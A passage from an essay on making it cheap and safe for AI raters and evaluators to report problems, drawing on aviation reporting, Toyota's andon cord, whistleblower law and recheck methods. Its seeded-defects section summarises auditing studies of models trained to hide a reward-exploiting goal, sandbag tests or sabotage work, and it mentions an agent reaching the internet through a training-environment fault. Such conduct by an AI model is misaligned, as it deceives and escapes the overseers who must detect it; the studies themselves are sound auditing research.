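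But training runs have deadlines too. Stopping one leaves expensive computers idle and delays the researchers who need the result, so five checks during training may give managers five occasions to hurry an evaluator. OpenAI accepted such a delay in September 2026, after one of its agents reached the internet through a fault in the training environment. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the task about two and a half hours after they began to investigate. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

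OpenAI's guidelines would also make the managers in charge of a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If the reviews give managers credit for investigating problems, they have a reason to encourage reports. But if every incident lowers their rating, they are in the same position as the Douglas workers with their black book, and may prefer that the evaluators find nothing.

Early tests can't replace a check of the finished model either, as GPT-6.1 Astra's decline in honesty from its predecessor suggests. It would be sensible for evaluators to do the slow work of inventing tests during training and keep the last weeks for repeating them on the version the public will use. How much they need to repeat depends on how much the model has changed since the earlier tests, and outside evaluators usually have to take the developer's word for that.

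## Making problems cheap and safe to report

More time lets an evaluator finish her tests, but it doesn't protect her if the result is unwelcome or she made a mistake. Suppose the rater in the earlier model realises that she approved a wrong dose yesterday. If she reports it, she loses a job worth $500 to her. If she says nothing, she loses the job only if someone finds out, and with a *q* of 1% her expected loss is $5. As long as discovery is uncertain, she loses less on average by staying silent, however much the job is worth. Now suppose her employer promises not to punish mistakes that people report themselves. Reporting then costs her only $4, for the ten minutes the write-up takes, so she does slightly better by reporting.

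### How pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has worked on roughly this principle since 1975. The FAA, which can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, set up a voluntary reporting programme that April. It decided that people would report more freely to somebody else, and in August it agreed that the space agency NASA would receive the reports. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can write to NASA about a hazard or an error. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

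1. The reporter describes what happened on a form that has a separate strip for her name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the names still in them.
3. If NASA needs to know more, it uses the strip to contact her.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time, sends it back to her as a receipt and keeps no copy.
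5. NASA deletes anything else that could identify her or the people she mentions. It then passes urgent warnings to the FAA.

Once NASA has returned the strip to the reporter, she holds the only proof that she wrote the report. She will need it if the FAA hears about the incident from someone else. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she acted inadvertently, sent the report within ten days and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows she isn't competent to fly. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for reports, and not to use them against anyone except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

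People use the system. It received its millionth report in March 2012, after 36 years, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* now puts the total at over 2 million, so the second million came much faster. Linda Connell, the programme's director in 2012, credited the reports with producing the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from unnecessary talk during critical parts of a flight. We can't tell from these totals how many people would have kept quiet without the immunity.

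Immunity may also make pilots less careful, since they can escape a fine by filling in a form. The FAA's conditions limit this risk. A finding that a pilot broke a rule stays on her record even when the penalty is waived, so she can't rely on a second waiver for five years. She also has to show that she acted inadvertently. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, an article by a law firm, describes a case in which a pilot didn't qualify because the NTSB agreed with a judge that his conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Strict rulings like this deny protection to careless pilots, but they also make careful pilots less sure that filing a report will protect them.

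An employer of raters could make the same distinction. A rater who overlooked a dose would qualify for immunity, but one who approved thirty answers without opening them would not, because she did it deliberately. This immunity should lead to more reports of misses and faulty tests, but it would do little to make people admit to concealment.

### When a higher count is good news

If a reporting scheme works, the organisation will look worse at first. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) studied drug errors in eight units of two American teaching hospitals. Edmondson expected to find fewer errors in well-led units. Over six months, trained investigators reviewed patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have, and the rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand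 patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about leadership and teamwork, and 159 replied.

The units with the best-rated nurse managers had the most recorded errors. The correlation between the error rate and the manager's coaching score was 0.74, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed each unit and ranked it on how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. In the most open unit, the manager considered it essential not to punish people for errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

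Good managers in Edmondson's study seem to have increased the number of errors people reported more than the number that occurred. Two results count against the alternative explanation, that these managers had sicker patients or busier units where more went wrong. Unpreventable harm from drugs was unrelated to how people rated their unit, although sicker patients would presumably have suffered more of it. And the correlation with coaching was strong for errors that investigators knew of only from voluntary reports (0.79) but much weaker for errors that also turned up in the charts (0.31, which could easily be chance in a sample of eight). Edmondson noted that she couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones, so the study doesn't show that open units were safer.

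The same thing could happen in AI work. In the earlier batch, careful checkers noticed 45 defects but hid 19, so they recorded only 26. If their employer makes reporting safe and they hide nothing, the recorded defect rate rises by 73%, even though the model is no worse. A manager who sees only the total may blame the model or the new reporting scheme. A developer that compares two vendors by their defect counts may renew the contract of the one whose raters hide defects. To interpret a change in the count, the developer needs a second source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, as Edmondson had with the charts.

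### A cord that people will pull

Toyota's assembly workers can report a problem without writing anything. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's booklet on its production system, which describes a rope above the line. When a worker notices something wrong, she pulls the rope, and a numbered lamp lights up on a signboard, the andon, to call a supervisor to her station. The line keeps moving until the end of the current job and stops there only if they haven't solved the problem.

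John Shook helped train the American staff of NUMMI, a California factory that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. In *How to Change a Culture* (2010), he recalls colleagues from General Motors asking whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied, "No, we intend to give them the obligation to stop it." In return, management promised that a team leader would come to help within the worker's job cycle, about a minute. Keeping that promise takes a lot of staff. The management scholar Jeff Liker says in Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024) that Toyota ideally has one team leader for every four or five workers.

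At another company's plant near Detroit in 1995, Shook watched a worker fit the wrong part to a car and realise moments later, after the car had moved on. The worker had no cord and no team leader nearby. He could have walked thirty paces to a red button that stopped the whole line, but that would probably have annoyed the supervisor who came running. He did nothing, and the car went on with the wrong part. He hid the defect because reporting it was so difficult and unpleasant, even though the factory had given him a way to do it.

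Installing a cord isn't enough either. Schifferes (2007) reported for the BBC in *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled theirs 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Schifferes attributed the low figure at Ford to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The comparison is crude, because the plants built different vehicles and the figures aren't adjusted for plant size or number of faults. Still, good workmanship seems an unlikely explanation for two pulls a week at a new plant.

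Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) includes a fuller explanation from Liker. Ford had spent a couple of years preparing with former Toyota staff and had created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Its finance department then compared the plant with another that built similar trucks without team leaders, and warned that the role would be cut unless there was proof of its value. Ford's seniority rules also let workers move between jobs, which broke up the teams. Liker believes the system would have worked with more time, but admits he can't prove it.

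A worker therefore needs to know that somebody with time to help will come quickly, and that the visit won't harm her. Shook explains that at Toyota her immediate supervisor can't dismiss her, because only the personnel department can do that. How the supervisor reacts to false alarms probably matters most, since a worker who is scolded for one will hesitate to report again. Even at Georgetown, people were at first afraid to pull the cord. Liker says this was the biggest surprise for Fujio Cho, who ran the plant.

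NUMMI took over a workforce with one of the worst records at General Motors, and within a year its quality was the best in the company. Shook gives the cord as the best example of what changed, but Toyota also changed the training, management and layoff policy, so nobody can say how much the cord contributed. The cord also helps only where it is installed. Testers at Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, had given up on telling their managers about problems.

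### Cords for raters and evaluators

A vendor could stop the timer whenever a rater flags a task, pay her for the write-up and leave the task out of her average time. In the earlier example, the pay would remove the $4 cost of a report, and leaving the task out of the average would remove the $5 risk of dismissal for slowness. Raters on an hourly wage are already paid for write-ups, but many still have to meet a target time, and stopping the clock for them is only a proposal. A vendor that tried it would have to limit the paid time, or some raters would flag sound answers to get a rest.

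Raters also need a way to say "I can't judge this" without losing money. Google's raters had a version of this option until the company withdrew it in December 2024. With an unpenalised option, a rater would be paid as usual for the time she had spent and keep her quality score, and the task would go to someone who knew the subject. If the task were dropped instead, the developer would collect ratings only on answers that are easy to judge.

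IBM's own annotators could message the researchers directly, while the vendor's annotators had to go through their employer. Giving every annotator a direct route to the developer would be fairly simple. A button in the rating software could send the developer the task number and the rater's comment without her name, much as NASA removes names before passing on a warning. The vendor might object, because its client would learn about bad instructions and unreliable scores before the vendor could explain them. The developer would probably have to require the button in the contract.

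In some places, senior managers have the authority to halt a release. OpenAI's managers cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company has proposed that any one of several senior managers could veto a training run. Neither arrangement gives that power to the evaluator who found the fault. Toyota's fixed stopping point suggests a compromise. After an evaluator raised an alarm, launch preparations could continue up to an agreed point, but no further until a named manager had answered her in writing. A false alarm would then cause little delay, and a manager who overruled her would have to put the reason on record.

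A few such records of dissent are already public, including METR's warnings about its short tests and Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6, both from outside organisations. Inside a company, the equivalent would be a rule that an evaluator's original conclusion stays attached to her result all the way up to the decision-makers, even if someone senior disagrees with it.

### What California protects

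All these arrangements depend on an employer's goodwill. When that fails, a law such as California's Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, can help. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bars them from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so most in-house safety evaluators should qualify.

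A danger is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The rater's wrong dose is far below that threshold.

The law is more useful against concealment than this suggests. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires the larger ones to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results. If a manager cuts an alarming result from the summary, the developer may have broken the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that any employee can then report the suspected violation to the authorities under California's older whistleblower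 law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the law was broken, but doesn't need proof. However, the developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so a complaint about how it interpreted a borderline score would probably fail.

Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and show the reports to their directors every quarter. If an employee sues over her dismissal, she must show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

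Companies rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) mentions a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. Concerns like hers would fall outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, though she would have some protection if she had reported something illegal.

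The Institute for Law & AI points out that the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the same law. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more.

### Contractors, and the view from Europe

An earlier draft of the Californian bill covered contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and the governor's expert panel had recommended including them. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final wording left them out, along with freelancers, temporary staff and outside partners. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation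 Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that the state defines "employee" and joint employers broadly, and advises developers to check that their contractors comply too. No court has accepted the argument that contractors are covered, so a rater can't safely rely on it. The law doesn't protect companies that evaluate models for developers.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors and suppliers as well as employees. It has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, the date that eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gave in advance. Enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models began the same day. People who work with a provider can send a report through a secure online tool to the EU's AI Office, which promises to keep it confidential, according to the European Commission's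 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This lets them report without going through either the vendor or the developer.

Anyone who learns of a breach through work can use the channel, but protection against retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law, according to AIWI, which publishes guidance for AI whistleblowers. An American rater without such a contract could therefore report a European breach in confidence but have no claim under the Directive if her employer found out and dismissed her. Some member states may also be slow to apply the new protection, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Reports must concern a possible violation of the Act, so an ordinary wrong answer doesn't qualify.

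| Who reports | Protection in California | Protection in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's risk staff | For catastrophic risks and violations of law | For breaches of the AI Act |
| Developer's other employees | For violations of law | For breaches of the AI Act |
| Vendor's employee | For violations of law, against her own employer | For breaches, if EU law governs her contract |
| Freelance rater or red teamer | Probably none | For breaches, if EU law governs her contract |
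| Outside evaluation company | None | Probably, as a supplier under an EU contract |
| Researcher with no link to the developer | None | Probably none |

These laws are less like the aviation system than they seem. In California, reports can go to the Attorney General, who also sues developers that break the rules, whereas the FAA deliberately had its reports sent to NASA, which couldn't punish anyone. NASA (2017) says its system is for learning, not whistleblowing. An authority with power over the company is useful to an evaluator who wants to accuse her manager, but AI workers have no public equivalent of NASA where they can admit to running a test wrongly.

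### Agreements to keep quiet

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. That June he signed an open letter against confidentiality agreements. Its 13 signatories, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

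Senate Bill 53 addresses part of this complaint. A frontier developer can no longer enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior at work. The list doesn't include journalists or the public, so this part of the law doesn't protect an employee who wants to publish a warning, as Kokotajlo did. As of August 2026, federal legal protection for AI whistleblowers was still only a proposal.

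Independent researchers may have agreed only to a model's terms of use, but those terms can forbid the prompts a red teamer needs to try. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts if they test models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Suspension may be the more immediate threat to a researcher without a lawyer.

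Their follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared body to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. The shared body would be valuable because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, and a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

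Parts of a safe reporting system now exist. Bug bounties apply only within the limits that each developer sets, so they don't help a tester who finds a problem outside those limits. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers, when they release a model, to publish a way for people to contact them. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Neither provision stops a developer from closing the account of someone who reports a problem.

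### Somebody has to read the reports

Easier reporting will also bring in more false alarms. In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, a careful rater flagged 45 of the 50 bad ones and 95 sound ones. Suppose reporting becomes so easy that she flags anything slightly suspicious and catches 48 bad ones. If she is no better at telling good answers from bad, signal detection theory implies that she will also flag about 198 sound ones. At two minutes a flag, her reviewers will need about three and a half more hours to check the 106 or so extra flags, and will find three more bad answers. The extra time is worthwhile if one of the three recommends a lethal dose, but not if they are all just slightly rude.

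Aviation shows that a large reporting system can handle a high volume of reports. By 2012 NASA was receiving more than 60,000 a year, and at least two qualified people assess each one, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The FAA pays for most of this work. Curl's small team had no comparable funding, and its bounty also attracted people with nothing real to report. Pilots get no money for reporting to NASA, though the waiver gives them a reason to report trivial lapses just in case.

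Reviewers who fall behind also stop answering, and people who hear nothing may conclude that nobody is reading their reports. Toyota promises help within a minute, but the EU's channel allows three months for feedback, or six in exceptional cases, and a developer may have released its next model by then. Anonymity makes answering harder, since NASA can't write back to people after returning their addresses to them. An anonymous reference number would let an AI rater check what had happened to her flag without giving her name.

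If a vendor's fixed fee has to cover reviewing the problems raters flag, each flag reduces its profit, and team leads will soon let raters know that flags are unwelcome. A developer that wants to hear about problems would do better to pay for the reviewers' hours separately.

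## Rechecking a sample of the work

Some raters will gain by keeping quiet even when reporting is easy and safe. An employer can change that by raising *q*, the chance that a rater loses her job for hiding a defect. The usual tools are backchecks, gold questions, seeded defects and comparisons between raters. These catch defects that raters missed as well as ones they hid, so they are better at measuring quality than at proving dishonesty.

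### Backchecks

In a backcheck, a second person independently repeats a randomly chosen check, and the employer compares the two results. The employer should draw the items after the rater has submitted her batch, so that she can't be careful with only those items. The second checker shouldn't see her verdicts, because approving them would be easier than judging the items independently.

Backchecks fail if somebody leaks the sample. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes an older study by Melville Dalton in which managers ordered to carry out surprise inspections telephoned the departments beforehand with the time and route, so the inspections only appeared to be a surprise. A team lead who shares a rater's quota has a similar reason to warn the rater or choose easy items for the recheck. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors also used backchecks.

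The number of rechecks depends on how common false passes are. If a share *p* of a rater's items are false passes, *n* random rechecks will catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of false passes | Rechecks for a 95% chance of catching one | The same, if the second checker spots only 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 |

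Dividing 3 by the share gives roughly the same answers. Small batches need slightly fewer rechecks, for example 57 instead of 59 for a batch of 1,000.

A vendor that rechecks 5% of the work draws two items from each batch of 40. It needs 30 batches from one rater to reach 59 rechecks, and by then a rater who hides two defects in every batch has hidden 60. Rechecks are therefore much better at exposing a habit than a single lie, which has only a 5% chance of being rechecked. Pooling results across raters is faster, because thirty raters supply 60 rechecks in one round of batches. That is enough to show that the group has a problem, but not who is causing it.

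The vendor is more likely to catch false passes if it rechecks more of the suspicious items, such as long answers that a rater approved in three seconds. It should still draw some items at random, because a sample of only suspicious items can't show how common false passes are overall.

### One caught error

In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, a careful rater who hid nothing missed 5 of the 50 defects, so about 0.5% of her items were false passes. Rechecking 59 items would have a 26% chance of catching at least one false pass.

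Suppose a vendor has 100 raters. Ninety are this careful and honest, and the other ten hide enough defects that 5% of their items are false passes. If the vendor rechecks 59 items from each rater and dismisses everyone with at least one error, it will lose nine or ten of the dishonest raters and about 23 honest ones. If it dismisses only raters with at least two errors, it will lose about eight dishonest raters and three honest ones.

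Even two errors don't prove concealment, because an honest rater who is tired or badly trained may also have a false-pass rate of 5%. To distinguish her from a dishonest rater, the vendor needs evidence of what she knew. Without that evidence, it would be fairer to respond to a bad recheck with training and more rechecks. But these deter hiding less than dismissal would, so the vendor can't count every error it catches towards *q*.

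### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer that the employer mixes into ordinary work without labeling it. A computer can grade the responses, and the same question can test a thousand raters. Gold questions quickly expose raters who approve everything without reading, and can show which raters know a subject, but they don't show what a rater did with any real item.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) says that a good gold question looks like the rest of the work and has an answer that almost every careful person would accept. If careful people are evenly split, a "wrong" answer isn't evidence of low effort. If the question stands out, a rater can concentrate on it and neglect the rest. The researchers looked for candidates among pairs of chatbot answers, using an automated judge to predict which answer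 people prefer and selecting the pairs on which it was most certain. They suggest that experts then filter the list.

Ninety people recruited through Prolific took part in a test of the idea. Each chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. For half the participants, the gold questions looked ordinary. For the other half, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold questions right.

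| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, if both gold answers were right | Accuracy on the other seven, if at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking gold questions separated good annotators from poor ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the other gold questions. Each half had only 45 people, so that difference could well be due to chance. The experiment also had no group without gold questions, so it can't show whether gold questions made anyone more careful.

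Because the gold questions were limited to pairs where the automated judge gave the preferred answer a probability above 99.99%, they tested attention more than expertise. The participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment were good at spotting swapped digits but missed most errors that required knowledge of the emissions rules. Many of them would have passed gold questions about swapped digits even though they couldn't catch the harder errors. A judge trained on hurried raters' scores may also give a wrong answer a very high probability, and raters who know the right answer would then be marked wrong on that gold question.

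Raters can learn to recognise gold questions. If a vendor has 20 of them and puts two in each batch, a rater could see them all in ten batches and then share them with other raters. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, and warn that too few leave the system open to attack. A vendor could add new gold questions from rechecked items on which several experts agreed.

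Most gold questions test whether a rater can find a defect, but not whether she will bother to report it. To test both, the employer could include some defects that take ten minutes to write up, and see whether raters let these through more often than equally visible defects that take one click to report.

### Paying for good results

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of basing pay on rechecks. In one, a rater gets a bonus if her score passes a threshold. In the other, her pay rises steadily with her score.

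A worker who only has to reach a pass mark is tempted to do just enough. The more items the employer checks, the more precisely her score reflects her effort, so she can aim closer to the pass mark with little risk of missing it. If her pay rises with her score, she has a reason to keep improving.

The researchers measure the employer's loss from being unable to observe the rater's care perfectly. With *n* rechecks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the bonus and 1/*n* under steadily rising pay. Going from 25 rechecks to 100 would therefore divide the loss by about 2.4 under the bonus and by 4 under rising pay. The researchers prove that no other contract makes the loss shrink faster. One advantage of the bonus, according to the gold-question paper, is that a pass mark gives the employer firmer control over the minimum level of care.

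These mathematical results assume that raters know exactly how much effort each score requires. Real raters don't, so they may aim well above the required score to be safe, or give up if they think they can't reach it. Still, the vendor's annotators in the IBM study, who were paid only for accepted conversations, did little more than reviewers insisted on.

### Faults planted on purpose

A seeded defect is a fault that somebody plants to see whether checkers find and report it. If they report 15 of 20 planted faults, an employer may infer that they also report about 75% of the real ones. If they have reported 30 real faults, there are probably about 40 in total. The estimate is too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find or quicker to write up than the real ones.

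AI researchers have begun to test auditors in this way. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective searched for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. In another exercise, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

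Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI auditors that can start afresh each time. A single auditor found the objective from the earlier exercise in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. Another AI auditor, which looked for any worrying behaviour, found seven of the ten that the researchers had planted, but a person had to read the many conversations it flagged. Anthropic cautions that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by themselves.

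*AuditBench* shows how much auditors' success depends on how the hidden defects are planted. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses, and counted a success if any guess was right. Its average success rate was 51% with the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviours from documents describing them and received weaker training against confessing. The rate was only 22% with the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. A developer could therefore make the same auditors look better or worse by changing how it plants the defects.

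Extra information sometimes made the investigator worse. With ordinary chat alone, it identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. When the researchers also gave it summaries from another auditing program, it succeeded in only 37, because it followed leads from the summaries instead of exploring on its own.

### Findings lost in the summary

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless ones. A program held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs.

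Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. But the program's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage by the other two, but these findings disappeared when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

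The two bad models would have wrongly passed if he had read only the reports, even though the program had detected the sabotage and nobody had concealed anything. A manager who reads only a summary of a human evaluation runs the same risk. Checking the summary against a few of the worst original results would be an easy precaution.

The test was easier than a real search for a deceptive model, since the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But it was harder in one respect, because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

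These exercises test whether auditors can find a fault, but not whether they would report an unwelcome one. Bowman knew he was playing a game, and a correct answer did not delay a launch. To test reporting as well, a developer would have to secretly plant a fault in a real evaluation close to the release date and see whether the finding reached the managers. If the finding appeared in the evaluator's draft but not in the final report, the developer would know at which stage it was dropped and whom to ask about it.

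Only a few people could know about the planted fault, and they would have to record it in advance and keep the faulty model from reaching the public. If such tests were frequent, evaluators might dismiss a real fault as another planted one. None of the published exercises tests auditors secretly.

### Comparing raters with one another

Employers can also give the same item to several raters and look for people who often disagree with the rest. This requires no expert or known answer. It works well against random guessing but, like averaging, fails when most raters make the same mistake.

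Simple agreement can be misleading when defects are rare. Two raters who each approve 98% of answers at random, without reading any, will agree about 96% of the time. Kappa, the measure that Ganguli and colleagues used for red-team attacks, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two random raters score zero. Two others who each flag 20 of 1,000 answers, ten of them the same, agree on 98% but have a kappa of about 0.49.

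*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, warns against using the same cut-off for every task, because agreement also depends on the number of categories, how common each one is and how subjective the question is.

### Paying for informative answers

Paying raters for agreeing with one another gives an honest rater a reason to hide an unusual finding. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a remedy called peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how well her report predicts what another rater will say.

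Their example concerns product reviews, but it also applies to chatbot answers. Suppose half the answers are good and half are bad, and raters find no fault in 85% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. A rater who finds a fault can work out that another rater still has a 54% chance of finding none. If her employer pays raters for agreeing with each other, she can expect to earn more by reporting no fault.

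Under peer prediction, the employer turns her report into a forecast of the other rater's report. If she reports "sound", the employer forecasts a 71% chance that the other rater will do the same. If she reports "faulty", the forecast is 54%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the other rater's actual report. All the scores are negative, so closer to zero is better.

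| Her report | Score if the other says "sound" | Score if the other says "faulty" | Average if she saw a fault | Average if she saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| "Sound" | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 | −0.60 |

Honesty gives her the better average in both cases, as long as the other rater is honest. She doesn't need to do the calculation herself if she trusts the employer to have done it properly. The employer can add a fixed sum so that she never owes money, and multiply the scores to strengthen the incentive.

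However, the incentive is weak, because a rater who saw a fault gains less than a tenth of a point by reporting it. To outweigh the $4 reporting cost in the earlier model, the employer would have to pay roughly $60 a point. A single $2 item could then change the rater's pay by more than $50, depending on what a stranger said. Shortening the write-up would be far cheaper.

Shared guessing is a more serious weakness. If all the raters call everything sound without reading it, each scores −0.34 every time, while honest raters average about −0.63. The lazy group scores higher for less work, and any member who starts reporting faults drops to −0.62. Miller and colleagues prove that a rater does best by being honest when the others are honest, but their proof doesn't rule out this outcome. A few gold questions would make approving everything riskier, since raters who did so would fail the ones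 with defects.

The employer also has to know how often raters find fault with good and bad responses, which it may not know for a new model. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method that doesn't require these rates. Each person gives an answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If raters expect 15% of their colleagues to call a response misleading and 30% do, "misleading" scores well even though most raters disagree.

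*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so the researchers could measure lying directly. The method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the fake items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. But recognising a name takes no effort, whereas a rater has to read an answer before she has an honest opinion to report.

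### When there is no right answer

Many judgements in AI evaluation have no agreed right answer. Careful people may disagree about which of two poems is better, or whether a joke is offensive. A rater who fails a recheck on such an item may simply have a different opinion from the second checker.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues show why this makes rechecks so inefficient. Their model assumes that a careless rater flips a coin. If 95% of careful people, including experts, would prefer the first of two answers, a careful rater will agree with a randomly chosen expert 90.5% of the time and a careless one 50%. About a dozen rechecks are enough to tell them apart fairly reliably. But if only 60% of careful people would prefer the first answer, the careful rater will agree with the expert 52% of the time, and telling the two raters apart with the same reliability would take nearly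 7,000 rechecks.

Real collections of answers contain a mixture of easy and hard choices. The researchers calculated the smallest number of rechecks that could reliably separate fully careful annotators from those who are careful on only 80% or 90% of items. In three of the four collections they examined, even a test given the division of opinion on every item needed 100 to 500 rechecks to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. An annotator might do 1,000 items a week. A company that could afford to have experts recheck several hundred of them might as well hire the experts to do the annotation, though it would still need a way to check their work.

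The researchers propose showing some items to the same annotator twice. A careful annotator should usually make the same choice both times, even if it is an unpopular one. Suppose she contradicts herself on 5% of repeated items. Someone choosing by coin flip would do so on half, so the two are easy to tell apart, however much annotators disagree with each other. In the researchers' calculations, this method often needed fewer items than expert rechecks, especially where most of the choices were close.

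But an annotator can be consistent without being careful. One who always picks the longer answer will never contradict herself, and one who remembers the item can repeat her earlier choice. Swapping the order of the answers would catch someone who always picks the first, but not someone who goes by length. An annotator who honestly misunderstands an item will probably misunderstand it the same way both times, so repeating it won't reveal the mistake either.

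If pay or dismissal depends on agreeing with an expert, raters will learn to guess what the expert thinks. A developer that wanted to know whether a joke offends people would learn only whether raters expect the expert to be offended. James notes that disagreement is more than noise, and that recording who holds which view can improve models trained on it.

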